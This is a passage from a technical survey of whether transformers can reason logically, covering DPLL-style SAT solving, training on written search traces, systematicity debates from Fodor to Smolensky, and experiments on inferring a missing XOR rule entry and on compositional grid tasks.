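Communication between positions becomes a limit when each lookup depends on the results of earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that, to perform certain sequences of dependent lookups exactly, constant-depth transformers need vectors whose length grows polynomially with the input. The proof is based on how much information positions can exchange, so it doesn't depend on the conjecture about TC0 and NC1. The limit matters most for language models in which each position can attend only to earlier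 ones. In these models, a rule's position can't combine it with a later rule, so the doubling method may fail for some orderings of the premises. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because each new token can attend to all the premises.

Yuan and colleagues also support their case with test scores from early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score on MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, with 23.44%, and GPT-5.2 Pro led on the hardest level of FrontierMath with 29.2%. Yuan and colleagues attributed the low scores to the intrinsic difficulty of combinatorial structures and discrete reasoning. By October, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced 722 manuscripts on 372 open research problems, including a computer-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 37 groups of results in combinatorics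 alone. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that the model solved under 10% of the problems it received, but mathematicians had not solved those problems either. The earlier scores also could not be evidence of a limit imposed by fixed depth, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro both write out long chains of thought before they answer.

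## Solving satisfiability problems step by step in text

Following a chain never requires a guess, because each vertex leads to only one other. Many deductions need trial and error, where the reasoner assumes something and takes it back if it leads to a contradiction. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) built a transformer that does this in writing, and it made no mistakes in their tests. They also trained transformers on written searches of the same kind. These models did well on formulas of the sizes used in training but failed on larger ones.

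### 3-SAT and the DPLL procedure

A literal is a simple proposition or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a 3-SAT formula joins clauses of at most three literals with "and". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes every clause true, and its clauses are then consistent. Deciding satisfiability also settles entailment. For example, the bounds of Logical Neural Networks could not derive R from "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R". As clauses, the two rules are "not P or R" and "not Q or R". Adding "not R" forces both P and Q to be false, which contradicts "P or Q". The four statements are inconsistent, so the original three entail R.

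Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time. The classic procedure is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It has three moves:

- **Deduce:** if all but one of the literals in a clause are false, make the remaining one true.
- **Assume:** if there is nothing to deduce, choose a value for a variable that has none.
- **Backtrack:** if all the literals in a clause are false, undo everything back to the latest assumption and reverse that assumption.

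Pan and colleagues give an example with four variables and six clauses. A correct search can go like this:

| Move | Clause responsible |
|---|---|
| Assume x₂ is true | |
| Assume x₁ is true | |
| Deduce that x₄ is false | not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₄ |
| Deduce that x₃ is true | not x₁ or x₃ or x₄ |
| Backtrack: x₁ is false | not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ |
| Deduce that x₄ is false | x₁ or not x₂ or not x₄ |
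| Backtrack: x₂ is false | x₁ or not x₂ or x₄ |
| Assume x₃ is true | |
| Assume x₄ is true | |
| Deduce that x₁ is true | x₁ or x₂ or not x₄ |

Every clause now contains a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable. If a clause had become false with no assumptions left to reverse, the formula would have been unsatisfiable. DPLL gives the correct answer whichever assumptions it makes, although poor ones make the search longer.

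### A deduction as an inner product

For a problem with p variables, Pan and colleagues represent each clause as a vector with 2p entries, one per literal. Suppose the clause is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where x₁ is false, x₃ is true and x₂ has no value yet.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | not x₁ | not x₂ | not x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literals in the clause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Literals that are not false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
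| Literals whose variable has a value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inner product of the clause with the "not false" vector is

1·0 + 1·1 + 0·1 + 0·1 + 0·1 + 1·0 = 1.

The network counts the literals in the clause that could still be true. Only one is left, so it must be true. Subtracting the bottom row from the top row gives (0, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0), and ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which stands for x₂. The subtraction also prevents the network from deducing a literal that is already true.

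An inner product of 0 would have indicated a conflict. To test whether the assignment already satisfies the formula, the network uses a vector of the true literals, whose inner product with every clause must be at least 1.

Attention can test all the clauses at once. The query is the current assignment's "not false" vector, and each clause's key is its own vector with the signs reversed. A clause with one literal that is not false scores −1, and a clause with two scores −2. An extra position at the start of the text has a fixed score of −1.5. If some clause scores −1, attention selects it and retrieves its literals. Otherwise, attention selects the extra position, which contributes only zeros. To detect conflicts, the extra position's score is set to −0.5, so attention selects a clause only if it scores 0.

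### A compiled network that solves every test formula

Pan and colleagues prove that, for any limits on the number of variables and clauses, a transformer with 7 layers and 5 attention operations per layer can decide whether each 3-SAT formula within those limits is satisfiable. The model first adds up the vectors of the literals in each clause and in the current assignment. It then tests for satisfaction, conflict and possible deductions, and chooses the next token by giving priority to a verdict, then backtracking, then deductions and finally new assumptions. After backtracking, it repeats the assignments it is keeping.

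The feed-forward layers use a slightly nonstandard activation that multiplies one weighted sum by the ReLU of another, which makes it easy to multiply two numbers exactly. But the deduction step needs only ordinary ReLU units.

Pan and colleagues also wrote a compiler, PARAT, which turns array-processing code into transformer weights. They used it to build a network for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas, three sets for each number of variables from 4 to 20. Every verdict was correct. The proof only outlines part of the translation into weights, so the tests are useful additional evidence.

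For a formula with p variables, the network writes at most p·2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million when p is 20. The number of clauses does not affect this limit, because the network checks them in parallel. On the test formulas, deduction made most of the guessing unnecessary, so the traces (the written records of the search) never exceeded 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables.

### Why the weights grow with the problem

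The proof first assumes an idealised attention that reads only the positions with the highest score. Softmax can't do this exactly, because it gives every position some positive weight. Suppose that one clause scores β points more than each of the others. Its share of the attention is

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))

where n is the number of clauses. With β = 5, the share is 63% for 88 clauses but only 14% for 880. Raising β to 10 increases the shares to 99.6% and 96%. For any fixed β, enough additional clauses will drown out the right one, so the gap has to grow roughly with the logarithm of n. A larger gap requires larger attention weights.

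The compiled network multiplies its attention scores by a factor β. On the paired formulas described below, accuracy was perfect once β reached 17.5. At lower values, accuracy fell as the number of variables rose. The clause vectors also get longer with more variables, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. A network compiled for 20 variables is therefore a complete solver only for formulas with up to 20 variables, and handling more requires new weights.

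### What training on written searches achieved

Pan and colleagues trained transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters on formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. Each training set had 500,000 formulas with complete traces. There are more than 10⁵⁶ ways to write a formula with only six variables, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers.

The formulas were of three types. Random formulas had uniformly chosen variables and negations, while skewed formulas favoured some literals over others. The third type came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed in a single literal.

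The pairs guard against shortcuts based on counting. A random 3-SAT formula is usually satisfiable if it has fewer than about 4.26 clauses per variable and usually unsatisfiable if it has more, so a model could do well on a broad mix of random formulas just by counting clauses. Pan and colleagues kept all their formulas close to this ratio, and each variable occurs almost the same number of times in both formulas of a pair. A model that relied on such counts would usually give both formulas the same answer and be right about half the time.

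*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to generate pairs like these. A program adds random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause. Every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes all the literals in that last clause false, so negating any one of them makes the clause true and the formula satisfiable again.

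The table gives the results, in per cent, for problems with 11 to 15 variables. A trace counts as fully correct only if every token follows the rules of DPLL, though the model may choose its own assumptions and the order of its deductions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct verdict | Fully correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Paired | 99.82 | 98.66 |
| Paired | Random | 99.11 | 98.56 |
| Paired | Skewed | 99.41 | 97.02 |
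| Random | Paired | 99.89 | 97.57 |
| Random | Random | 99.75 | 97.99 |
| Random | Skewed | 99.74 | 95.98 |
| Skewed | Paired | 99.81 | 86.06 |
| Skewed | Random | 99.55 | 91.70 |
| Skewed | Skewed | 99.48 | 91.51 |

For 6 to 10 variables, the verdicts were at least 99.88% correct, and between 88.72% and 99.40% of the traces were fully correct.

The verdicts hardly depended on how the training formulas were sampled, whereas the BERT trained on SimpleLogic did much worse when the sampling method changed. Writing out the steps could plausibly explain this difference, but Pan and colleagues did not train a comparison model without them. Their three sources of formulas may also be more alike than the two used for SimpleLogic, since they share the same sizes and ratio of clauses to variables.

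### Correct verdicts from incorrect derivations

A fully correct DPLL trace always ends in the right verdict, but a trace with mistakes can too. The model trained on skewed formulas gave the right verdict for 99.81% of the paired formulas but a fully correct trace for only 86.06%, so for nearly 14% it reached the right verdict through a trace with at least one invalid step. Because there are only two possible verdicts, an invalid step often does not change the result.

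A sample trace in the appendix to Pan and colleagues' paper happens to illustrate this. It works on the formula in the example above and reaches x₂ false, x₃ true and x₄ true. It then sets x₁ to false instead of true, which breaks the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄". The trace still ends with "satisfiable", which is correct, although its assignment does not satisfy the formula.

Such errors matter more when the model answers "unsatisfiable" than when it proposes a solution. Anyone can check a proposed solution by evaluating the clauses, without looking at how the model found it. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no such short check. The trace has to show that every possibility fails, and one invalid deduction can remove the branch that contains a solution.

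### Why larger formulas are harder

The trained models' accuracy fell steeply on formulas with more variables than the training formulas had. Pan and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, in which the size of the network depends on the number of variables. But the compiled network handles 4 to 20 variables with a single set of weights, so the theory doesn't explain why models trained on 11 to 15 variables fail before they reach 20. Unfamiliar variable names can't be the reason either, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the names so that the models saw all 20 in training.

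The models are also unlikely to have failed because they ran out of space. They could process 850 tokens, and a formula with 20 variables takes up at most 352, which leaves enough room for a search as short as the compiled network's. The failure therefore seems to come from training, although the trained models also differ from the compiled one in their activation function and in how they represent positions.

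Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, identify two operations that generalize poorly to longer traces: copying text that contains repetitions, and finding the most recent of several values for the same item. DPLL traces require both, because the model repeatedly copies its assignments and has to ignore the old ones. Kraus and colleagues did not test 3-SAT, so this is only a likely cause.

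They prove that, for an idealised learner with a fixed vocabulary and standard position markers, learning from short traces can carry over to all longer ones only for problems in TC0. This limit applies even though the model writes out its steps in a chain of thought. A vocabulary that grows with the problem removes the limit. Each place in the input then gets its own label, or signpost, which the model can write down to refer to that place. The model also records changes, such as "from 0 to 1", instead of just new values, so it can work out the current value by counting the changes in each direction instead of finding the latest one.

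Kraus and colleagues tested both ideas on small transformers trained on inputs of up to 30 or 50 symbols. By recording changes, the models could determine whether a string twice the training length had an even number of 1s, a task where an ordinary written solution failed. Signposts helped them evaluate logical formulas and track rearrangements of five objects. In the rearrangement task, signposts alone let the models handle inputs 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. These gains still fall far short of DPLL, which works on inputs of any length.

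### Decisions that depend on old steps

A model may also learn to react to the history of a search instead of its current state, even though whether to backtrack depends only on whether the current assignment makes a clause false. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on searches through 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. An outside program made the deductions and exposed conflicts, while the model chose the assumptions and decided when to backtrack. Given the same state with two different histories, an ordinary model preferred the same next action in only 71% of cases.

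Phua and colleagues then blocked attention from each step to all earlier steps but left the formula visible. They trained both versions on the same traces, and all the test formulas were satisfiable. The table shows the share of formulas each version solved.

| | Full history in the input | Only the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Attention to earlier steps blocked | 28.9% | 93.4% |

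The blocked version did badly with the full history because the growing text pushed the current step into positions that had not occurred in training. When position numbering restarts at each step, the block makes it impossible for the history to influence the decision, though the decision can still be wrong. Without the outside program to make the deductions, every model solved almost none of the problems.

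Discarding old steps also keeps the text short during a long search. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Sudoku experiments in which the model reasons in segments about as long as those in training, but the total reasoning can be orders of magnitude longer. The paper describes this as much easier than handling larger problems.

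### Networks that repeat the same layer

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduces NeuroSAT, a different design that handles larger formulas better. It has a vector for each literal and each clause. Each clause exchanges messages with its literals, and the network repeats this for as many rounds as needed, using the same weights each time. The formula determines the connections, so a larger formula adds vectors but needs no new weights. NeuroSAT learned only from whether each formula was satisfiable, yet it solved substantially larger and harder problems than those in training by running for more rounds.

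Mojžíšek and colleagues trained simpler networks of this kind to find solutions. In their comparison of designs, the best network solved 68.8% of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables. They count the answer as "unsatisfiable" whenever the network finds no solution, so it is right about every unsatisfiable formula. This gives an accuracy of 84.4% on an even mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, although the network never proves a formula unsatisfiable. It can only prove a formula satisfiable, by presenting a solution that satisfies every clause.

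### General language models on paired formulas

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 general language models pairs of 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable. They counted a pair as solved only if the model classified both formulas correctly, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half the formulas right but solves no pairs. On formulas with 25 or more variables, models without extended reasoning typically solved fewer than 20% of the pairs, even though their accuracy on individual formulas was around 50%.

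GPT-5 solved 79% of the pairs with 25 variables. In a further run with 50 variables it solved 35%, but most attempts timed out and only about a fifth finished. These figures are weak evidence about newer models. GPT-5 did much better when every clause had only two literals, and continued to do well with up to 50 variables. A clause such as "not A or B" means "if A then B", so these problems can be solved by following chains of implications, without exponential search.

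Trained models can still help with much larger formulas if they leave the deductions to a conventional solver. The models in *SAT-ACT* (2026) only choose which assumption the solver should try next, so a bad choice can slow the solver down but can't make it draw a false conclusion. Without further training, they also reduced search on formulas with 200 to 400 variables, which are substantially larger than those in the main experiments.

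## Inferring a rule case that was left out of training

The transformers trained on written SAT searches failed on formulas larger than those in training. A network can also fail on a problem no larger than those in training if it combines familiar parts in a new way. Philosophers raised this objection decades before language models existed.

### Systematicity and tensor products

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks could not explain it. They contrasted people who speak a language with someone who has only memorised a phrase book. That person may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they learned each phrase separately.

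Inference is systematic too. People who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R". In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a single unit stood for each whole proposition, so the units for these two premises had no parts in common. The connections might support both inferences, just one, or only inferences from premises with an odd number of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network without such gaps, but objected that nothing in the design ruled them out. Their argument is therefore about what the design guarantees, not what a network can represent.

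Symbolic programs don't automatically have this guarantee either. A programmer can write a rule that takes apart any "and" sentence, but can also write one that works only when the number of parts is odd. Representing sentences by their parts makes the general rule easy to write, but doesn't require it.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how vectors can represent the structure of a sentence. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each role in the sentence has a vector, and so does each person who can fill it. For each pair of person and role, multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other gives a table called their tensor product, as in Domingos's embedded relations. The sum of these tables represents the sentence.

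For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved be (1, 1). The two sentences are then:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |

Taking the inner product of each row with (1, −1) recovers the lover. This vector has an inner product of 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role, so it removes the loved person's contribution. "John loves Mary" gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is John's vector, and "Mary loves John" gives Mary's. Smolensky proves that such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The role vectors need not be perpendicular. Taking inner products with the lover role itself would not work here, because it gives (4, 3), the sum of John's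 and Mary's vectors.

Replacing each row (p, q) of these tables with (p, p − q) turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", whichever vectors represent the two people. The replacement is multiplication by a fixed matrix, as in a standard layer.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected Smolensky's solution because tensor products lack real constituents. The word "John" is physically part of the sentence "John loves Mary". No part of the table with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) is John's vector, although a calculation can recover it. They concluded that the theory can't explain why the ability to think one thought must come with the ability to think the other. Hadley disputes this argument and adds that, if it were correct, other connectionist models would probably fare no better. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally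 unclear whether the proposed models met the challenge, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still held that Smolensky's solution failed.

For deduction, it hardly matters whether the parts are physically present, as long as the network can operate on them, as it does in the role swap. The point about necessity is harder to answer. The swap depends on particular weights, and with other weights the same layer could treat John differently from Mary. Whether a trained network is systematic therefore depends on which weights training produces.

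### SCAN and meta-learning

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN in 2018 to measure systematicity. It is a set of simple commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The recurrent networks they tested did well on randomly selected new commands, but badly when the training data contained "jump" only by itself and the test combined it with other words.

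In 2023 Lake and Baroni obtained much more systematic behaviour from a standard transformer by changing its training, without changing its layers. They used meta-learning, in which a model is trained on a long series of small tasks. Each task had its own invented grammar, so the model had to work out the meanings of the words from a few examples in its input. Training therefore directly rewarded systematic behaviour.

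### An XOR rule with one missing case

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests whether a transformer can infer a case that never appears directly in its training data. Some critics of language models hold that transformers can only interpolate, meaning that they predict new cases from their similarity to training examples.

The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change at once by the same rule. Gray joined 101 cells into a ring. Each cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray removed one entry from the direct training signal. Wherever its pattern occurred, at any time step, the training error excluded the model's prediction for the middle cell.

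Suppose that the missing pattern is 101, which should give 0. The other seven patterns differ from it as follows:

| Cells that differ from 101 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 010 | 1 |

Changing any one input changes the value of XOR, so the three patterns most similar to the omitted one all have the opposite value. A method that copies the nearest neighbour, or takes a majority vote among the nearest three, will therefore predict 1, which is wrong. The vote is also wrong with five neighbours (3 to 2) and with all seven (4 to 3).

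Giving similar patterns more weight doesn't help. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of patterns that differ from the omitted one in one, two and three cells. No weight is negative, and closer patterns never weigh less than more distant ones. The wrong answer receives 3w₁ + w₃ and the right one 3w₂. Since w₁ is at least w₂, the right answer can at best tie. A Gaussian kernel, a common measure of similarity, sets each weight to rᵈ, where d is the number of differing cells and r is between 0 and 1. For r = ½, the wrong answer receives 1.625 and the right one 0.75.

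Gray also proves the result for methods that do more than vote. Kernel regression and Gaussian processes fit functions that tend to change slowly between similar inputs. XOR changes whenever a single cell changes, so these methods also predict the wrong value for the missing pattern. Decision trees group patterns that have the same values in certain cells. Any such group of two or more patterns contains equally many 0s and 1s, so leaving one pattern out of training gives the rest of its group a majority for the wrong value.

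These proofs depend on how the method measures similarity. Grouping the patterns by whether they contain an even number of 1s would put 101 with 000, 011 and 110, and a vote within that group would be right. But someone would have to know the rule to choose this grouping. Learned embeddings don't provide it either. Gray proves that, for cells at a fixed position in the row, training the embeddings doesn't change the relative distances between the embedded patterns before the transformer's layers process them.

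### Indirect evidence from later steps

The model receives a starting row and predicts the next four rows. A wrong value for 101 in the first predicted row causes errors in the second, including at some cells whose values do count in training. The table shows a stretch of seven cells. Each new row is two cells shorter because the end cells depend on neighbours outside the stretch.

| | 101 gives 0 (correct) | 101 gives 1 (wrong) |
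|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 |
| After one step | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 |
| After two steps | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 |

The middle cell of the starting row has the missing pattern, 101. Training ignores the model's error at that cell after one step, but after two steps the model gets all three cells shown wrong. In the correct history their patterns are 110, 100 and 000. None of these is the missing pattern, so all three errors count towards the training error. If the model applies the rule's other seven entries correctly, changing its value for 101 removes all three errors.

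With only one predicted row, the data would fit either value for the missing entry, so no method could infer it from the data alone. Gray checked whether two rows are enough by treating the output at every cell with the missing pattern as an unknown. A starting row contained 12.5 unknowns on average, and the visible cells of the second row gave about 31 equations, which determined the unknowns in every case. Two rows therefore provide enough evidence to infer the missing entry, even though it is never directly supervised.

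For training to use this evidence, an error in the second row has to affect the weights that produced the first. Gray's main method feeds the model's probabilities back in as the next input. If the model predicts a cell as 1 with probability 0.7, the next step receives 0.7. A small change in that probability changes later errors slightly, so training can compute a gradient through it. A harder version rounds each probability to 0 or 1 before feeding it back and uses an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding.

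### How often training found the missing entry

Gray trained two-layer transformers and counted a run as successful if the model correctly predicted at least 70% of the cells with missing patterns. The table includes a related rule that depends on five cells instead of three and has 32 entries, eight of which were missing. That rule is not pure XOR, so the proof that interpolation must fail does not apply to it.

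| Rule and missing entries | Training method | Successful runs | Mean accuracy on missing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, each of the 8 entries in turn | Probabilities fed back, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| XOR, the 6 entries that had always failed | Probabilities fed back, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 entries | Probabilities fed back, 50 epochs | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
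| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 entries | Rounded values fed back | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 entries | One step only | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

All 8 successes in the short XOR runs came from two of the eight entries, each of which succeeded in four of ten runs. Gray reran only the other six entries for 220 epochs. Four of those six succeeded in all ten runs, and the other two succeeded in three and four runs. The total of 47 successes in 60 runs is therefore not a success rate for the whole rule.

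Only 8 of the 80 XOR runs succeeded and the mean accuracy was 10.6%, so the failed runs must have been wrong almost every time, as a similarity method would be, rather than guessing. Accuracy on the missing entry stayed near 0% until accuracy on the visible cells passed about 85%, and then rose sharply in the successful runs. Gray attributes the delay to the many other errors early in training, which hide the errors that the missing entry causes. The transformer thus tends to start with the answer that interpolation would give, and the indirect evidence has to overcome it.

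For the five-cell rule with one predicted step, 63.1% is essentially no better than the 62.5% from always choosing the more common value. The low success rate with rounded values suggests that smooth feedback matters a great deal but isn't essential. On another three-cell rule, 10 of 60 runs with rounded values recovered entries that a vote among the three nearest neighbours would get wrong.

Learning was also easier when more entries were visible. With the five-cell rule, all ten runs succeeded when 14 of the 32 entries were missing, but none did when 16 were missing. With a second five-cell rule, whose structure links its entries more closely, all ten runs still succeeded with 24 missing.

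Gray describes some of the unsuccessful XOR runs as settling on a different rule that fits the visible data. The equations have only one solution, but they assume that the same truth table applies at every step. A transformer has access to the whole row and can assign any probability to an ignored cell. A value such as 0.9 could then carry information to the next step without being a correct prediction.

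### What the trained network computes

Gray examined two models that were right about the missing entry every time. To describe how their output depends on the left, centre and right cells (L, C and R), Gray fitted a polynomial with eight coefficients. For true-or-false inputs, XOR itself is

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR.

The fitted coefficients for the products ranged from −25.3 to +46.1, roughly the ratio of −2 to 4. The polynomial's zero error, which Gray also stresses, is not evidence for XOR, because eight coefficients can exactly fit any function of eight patterns.

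Gray trained simple linear classifiers to read values from the models' internal vector at each cell. Before the first layer, the classifiers identified the left and right neighbours with about 52% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing. After the first layer, accuracy was about 75% for the neighbours but only 57% for the XOR of the three cells. After the second layer, accuracy for the XOR was 98.4%. Disabling the second layer reduced the models' accuracy on the missing entry to zero. In one model, a single unit was, on average, fully active when the XOR was 1 and inactive when it was 0.

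Attention can fetch the neighbouring cells, and the ReLU units can then combine them. Gray proves that one transformer block can compute any rule on three cells with eight ReLU units, one for each row of the truth table.

The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, at least when similarity means closeness between the inputs as given. One counterexample would be enough, and Gray has dozens. For comparison, Gray also gave random forests, which average many decision trees, the starting rows and the visible cells from all four later steps. With 500 trees, they got all the supervised patterns right but only 0.2% to 0.4% of the missing ones.

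The failed runs are just as important for judging reliability. They used the same architecture and the same kind of data as the successful ones, so these do not guarantee the right entry, and neither does high accuracy on the visible cells. The usual pretraining of language models also lacks the feedback that worked best here, since it supplies the correct earlier words at each step instead of the model's own probabilities.

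### A missing pair of operators

A further experiment by Gray does use ordinary training on written sequences. The model receives five whole numbers, a, b, c, d and u, which satisfy

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d

where each operator is one of seven, such as AND, XOR or a shift of the binary digits. The model has to identify both operators and write out two calculations, e = a op₁ b and f = e op₂ u. Training covers 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operators, and the test uses the one left out. Each operator therefore appears in both places during training, but one combination never does, much as in the case of John and Mary.

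The models were right on 88% to 94% of problems with pairs from training. On the missing pairs, they averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% across pairs. Nearest-neighbour methods scored 0%, and kernel regression averaged 4.3%. The written calculations helped the models. For XOR followed by OR, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 29.1% when they wrote only the operators' names.

A conventional program estimated a table for each operator from the training examples and then tried every pair. It scored between 99.2% and 100% on the seven missing pairs for which Gray reports its results in detail, so the models missed information that was available in the training examples. The transformers did more than interpolate, but they still had gaps of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

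### New interactions between familiar actions

TranSGrid, a test from September 2026, requires longer combinations. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) gave transformers two 6-by-6 boards of digits and asked for a sequence of actions that turns one into the other. The ten types of action shift a row or column, swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a block of four cells. A program runs the model's sequence and accepts any sequence that produces the target board.

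The actions can largely cancel each other out. For example, shifting a row left, a column up, the row right and the column down takes four actions but changes only three cells overall, while a single row shift moves six. Qi and colleagues defined 12 such combinations of three to five actions and included up to three of them in each TranSGrid problem. They trained seven models on 30 million problems with one to nine actions. The ordinary test set came from the same generator as the training data, but its problems had up to 12 actions. The table gives the share of problems that the largest model solved.

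| Test | Actions in the reference solution | One answer | Any of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out problems | 1–12 | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all | 1–12 | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, easy | 1–4 | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| TranSGrid, medium | 5–8 | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| TranSGrid, hard | 9–12 | 15.8% | 21.3% |

Most of the hard problems need more actions than any in training, so the 15.8% reflects the difficulty of both new combinations and longer solutions. The medium problems give better evidence about new combinations because all their reference solutions are within the range of lengths seen in training. The largest model solved 54.3% of them, while the larger models generally did well on ordinary problems of similar length.

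One possible reason is that the models rely on a shortcut, like the rule counting in SimpleLogic. In random sequences, more actions usually change more cells, so the number of changed cells is a good clue to the length of the solution. Actions that cancel each other make this clue misleading. Qi and colleagues found that the models did worse when a solution contained many more actions than the number of changed cells would suggest. When they changed the problems of up to nine steps so that the actions affected separate parts of the board, the largest model's overall score rose to 78.4%, almost the same as on the ordinary test.

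TranSGrid tests search as well as deduction, because the model has to find a suitable sequence of actions, not just work out what a given sequence does. Another variant removes most of the search by supplying every action except the last. Qi and colleagues compare this variant to SCAN, where the input already specifies what to do. The largest model solved only 65.3% of these problems with one answer and 78.4% with eight. The abstract describes both variants as returning scores to roughly the ordinary level, which overstates the 65.3% result. To choose the last action, the model has to track the board through all the earlier ones, and it does this without writing down the intermediate boards.

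The results do not indicate a fixed limit on what the architecture can do. On medium problems, the score rose from 1.4% for the smallest model, with about one million parameters, to 54.3% for the largest, with 88 million. Even the largest is much smaller than current language models.

### Supervising the intermediate states

Training can also include the correct state after each action. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, November 2026) adds outputs that have to predict these states from the model's internal vectors. In one task, Folding, the model reads a list of folds in a sheet of paper and has to identify which cells a punch through the folded sheet would perforate. In the other, GridShift, it tracks marked labels through a series of row and column shifts. Training used one to four operations, and the main test used five to eight. An answer counts only if it is completely correct.

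Gokul and Meher also varied how the models represent positions. Absolute encodings use a separate learned vector for each position, so an input longer than any seen in training uses some vectors that were never trained. Rotary encodings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their inner product depends on the distance between their positions.

| Position encoding | State supervision | Folding, 5–8 operations | GridShift, 5–8 operations |
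|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Absolute | Yes | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Rotary | No | 65.1% | 57.5% |
| Rotary | Yes | 66.7% | 59.8% |

According to the abstract, the improvement on longer sequences of operations came from state supervision, but in these figures rotary positions produced nearly all of it. State supervision gave almost no improvement by itself and about two percentage points when added to rotary positions. It may help larger models more. At 26 million parameters, it raised accuracy on longer Folding problems from 54.6% to 62.8%, with a gain in all five pairs of runs.

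Gokul and Meher's control experiments don't establish their claim that the supervised states have to be exact. Training on random, shuffled or scrambled states did not help, but the control models probably lacked rotary positions, which would explain their poor results whatever states they learned from. The controls' scores are close to those of models with absolute positions. A control with no state supervision and 50% more training scored 5.0% on GridShift problems with both larger grids and more operations, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training with rotary positions.

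A failure on longer problems need not come from the standard layers. Models with absolute position encodings could perform four operations but almost never five to eight, and switching to rotary encodings, which changes how attention locates its inputs, fixed most of these failures.

No version handled larger grids well. Training used grids with sides of four and six cells. Accuracy on grids with sides of eight cells was at most 19.6% for Folding and 31.4% for GridShift, even with no more operations than in training. A conventional program would run the same instructions on the larger grid.

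## Syllogisms, and right verdicts with wrong explanations

Most of the experiments so far used families of problems too large to test completely. Syllogisms have only 256 forms, so researchers can test a model on all of them. In one test, GPT-5 judged all 256 correctly, but its explanations were wrong for about a tenth of them. Dong, Jamnik and Liò argue in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (June 2026) that more training data cannot fix this. They are right that a perfect test score is not a proof, but their other arguments don't show that learning from data must fail.

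### The 256 forms

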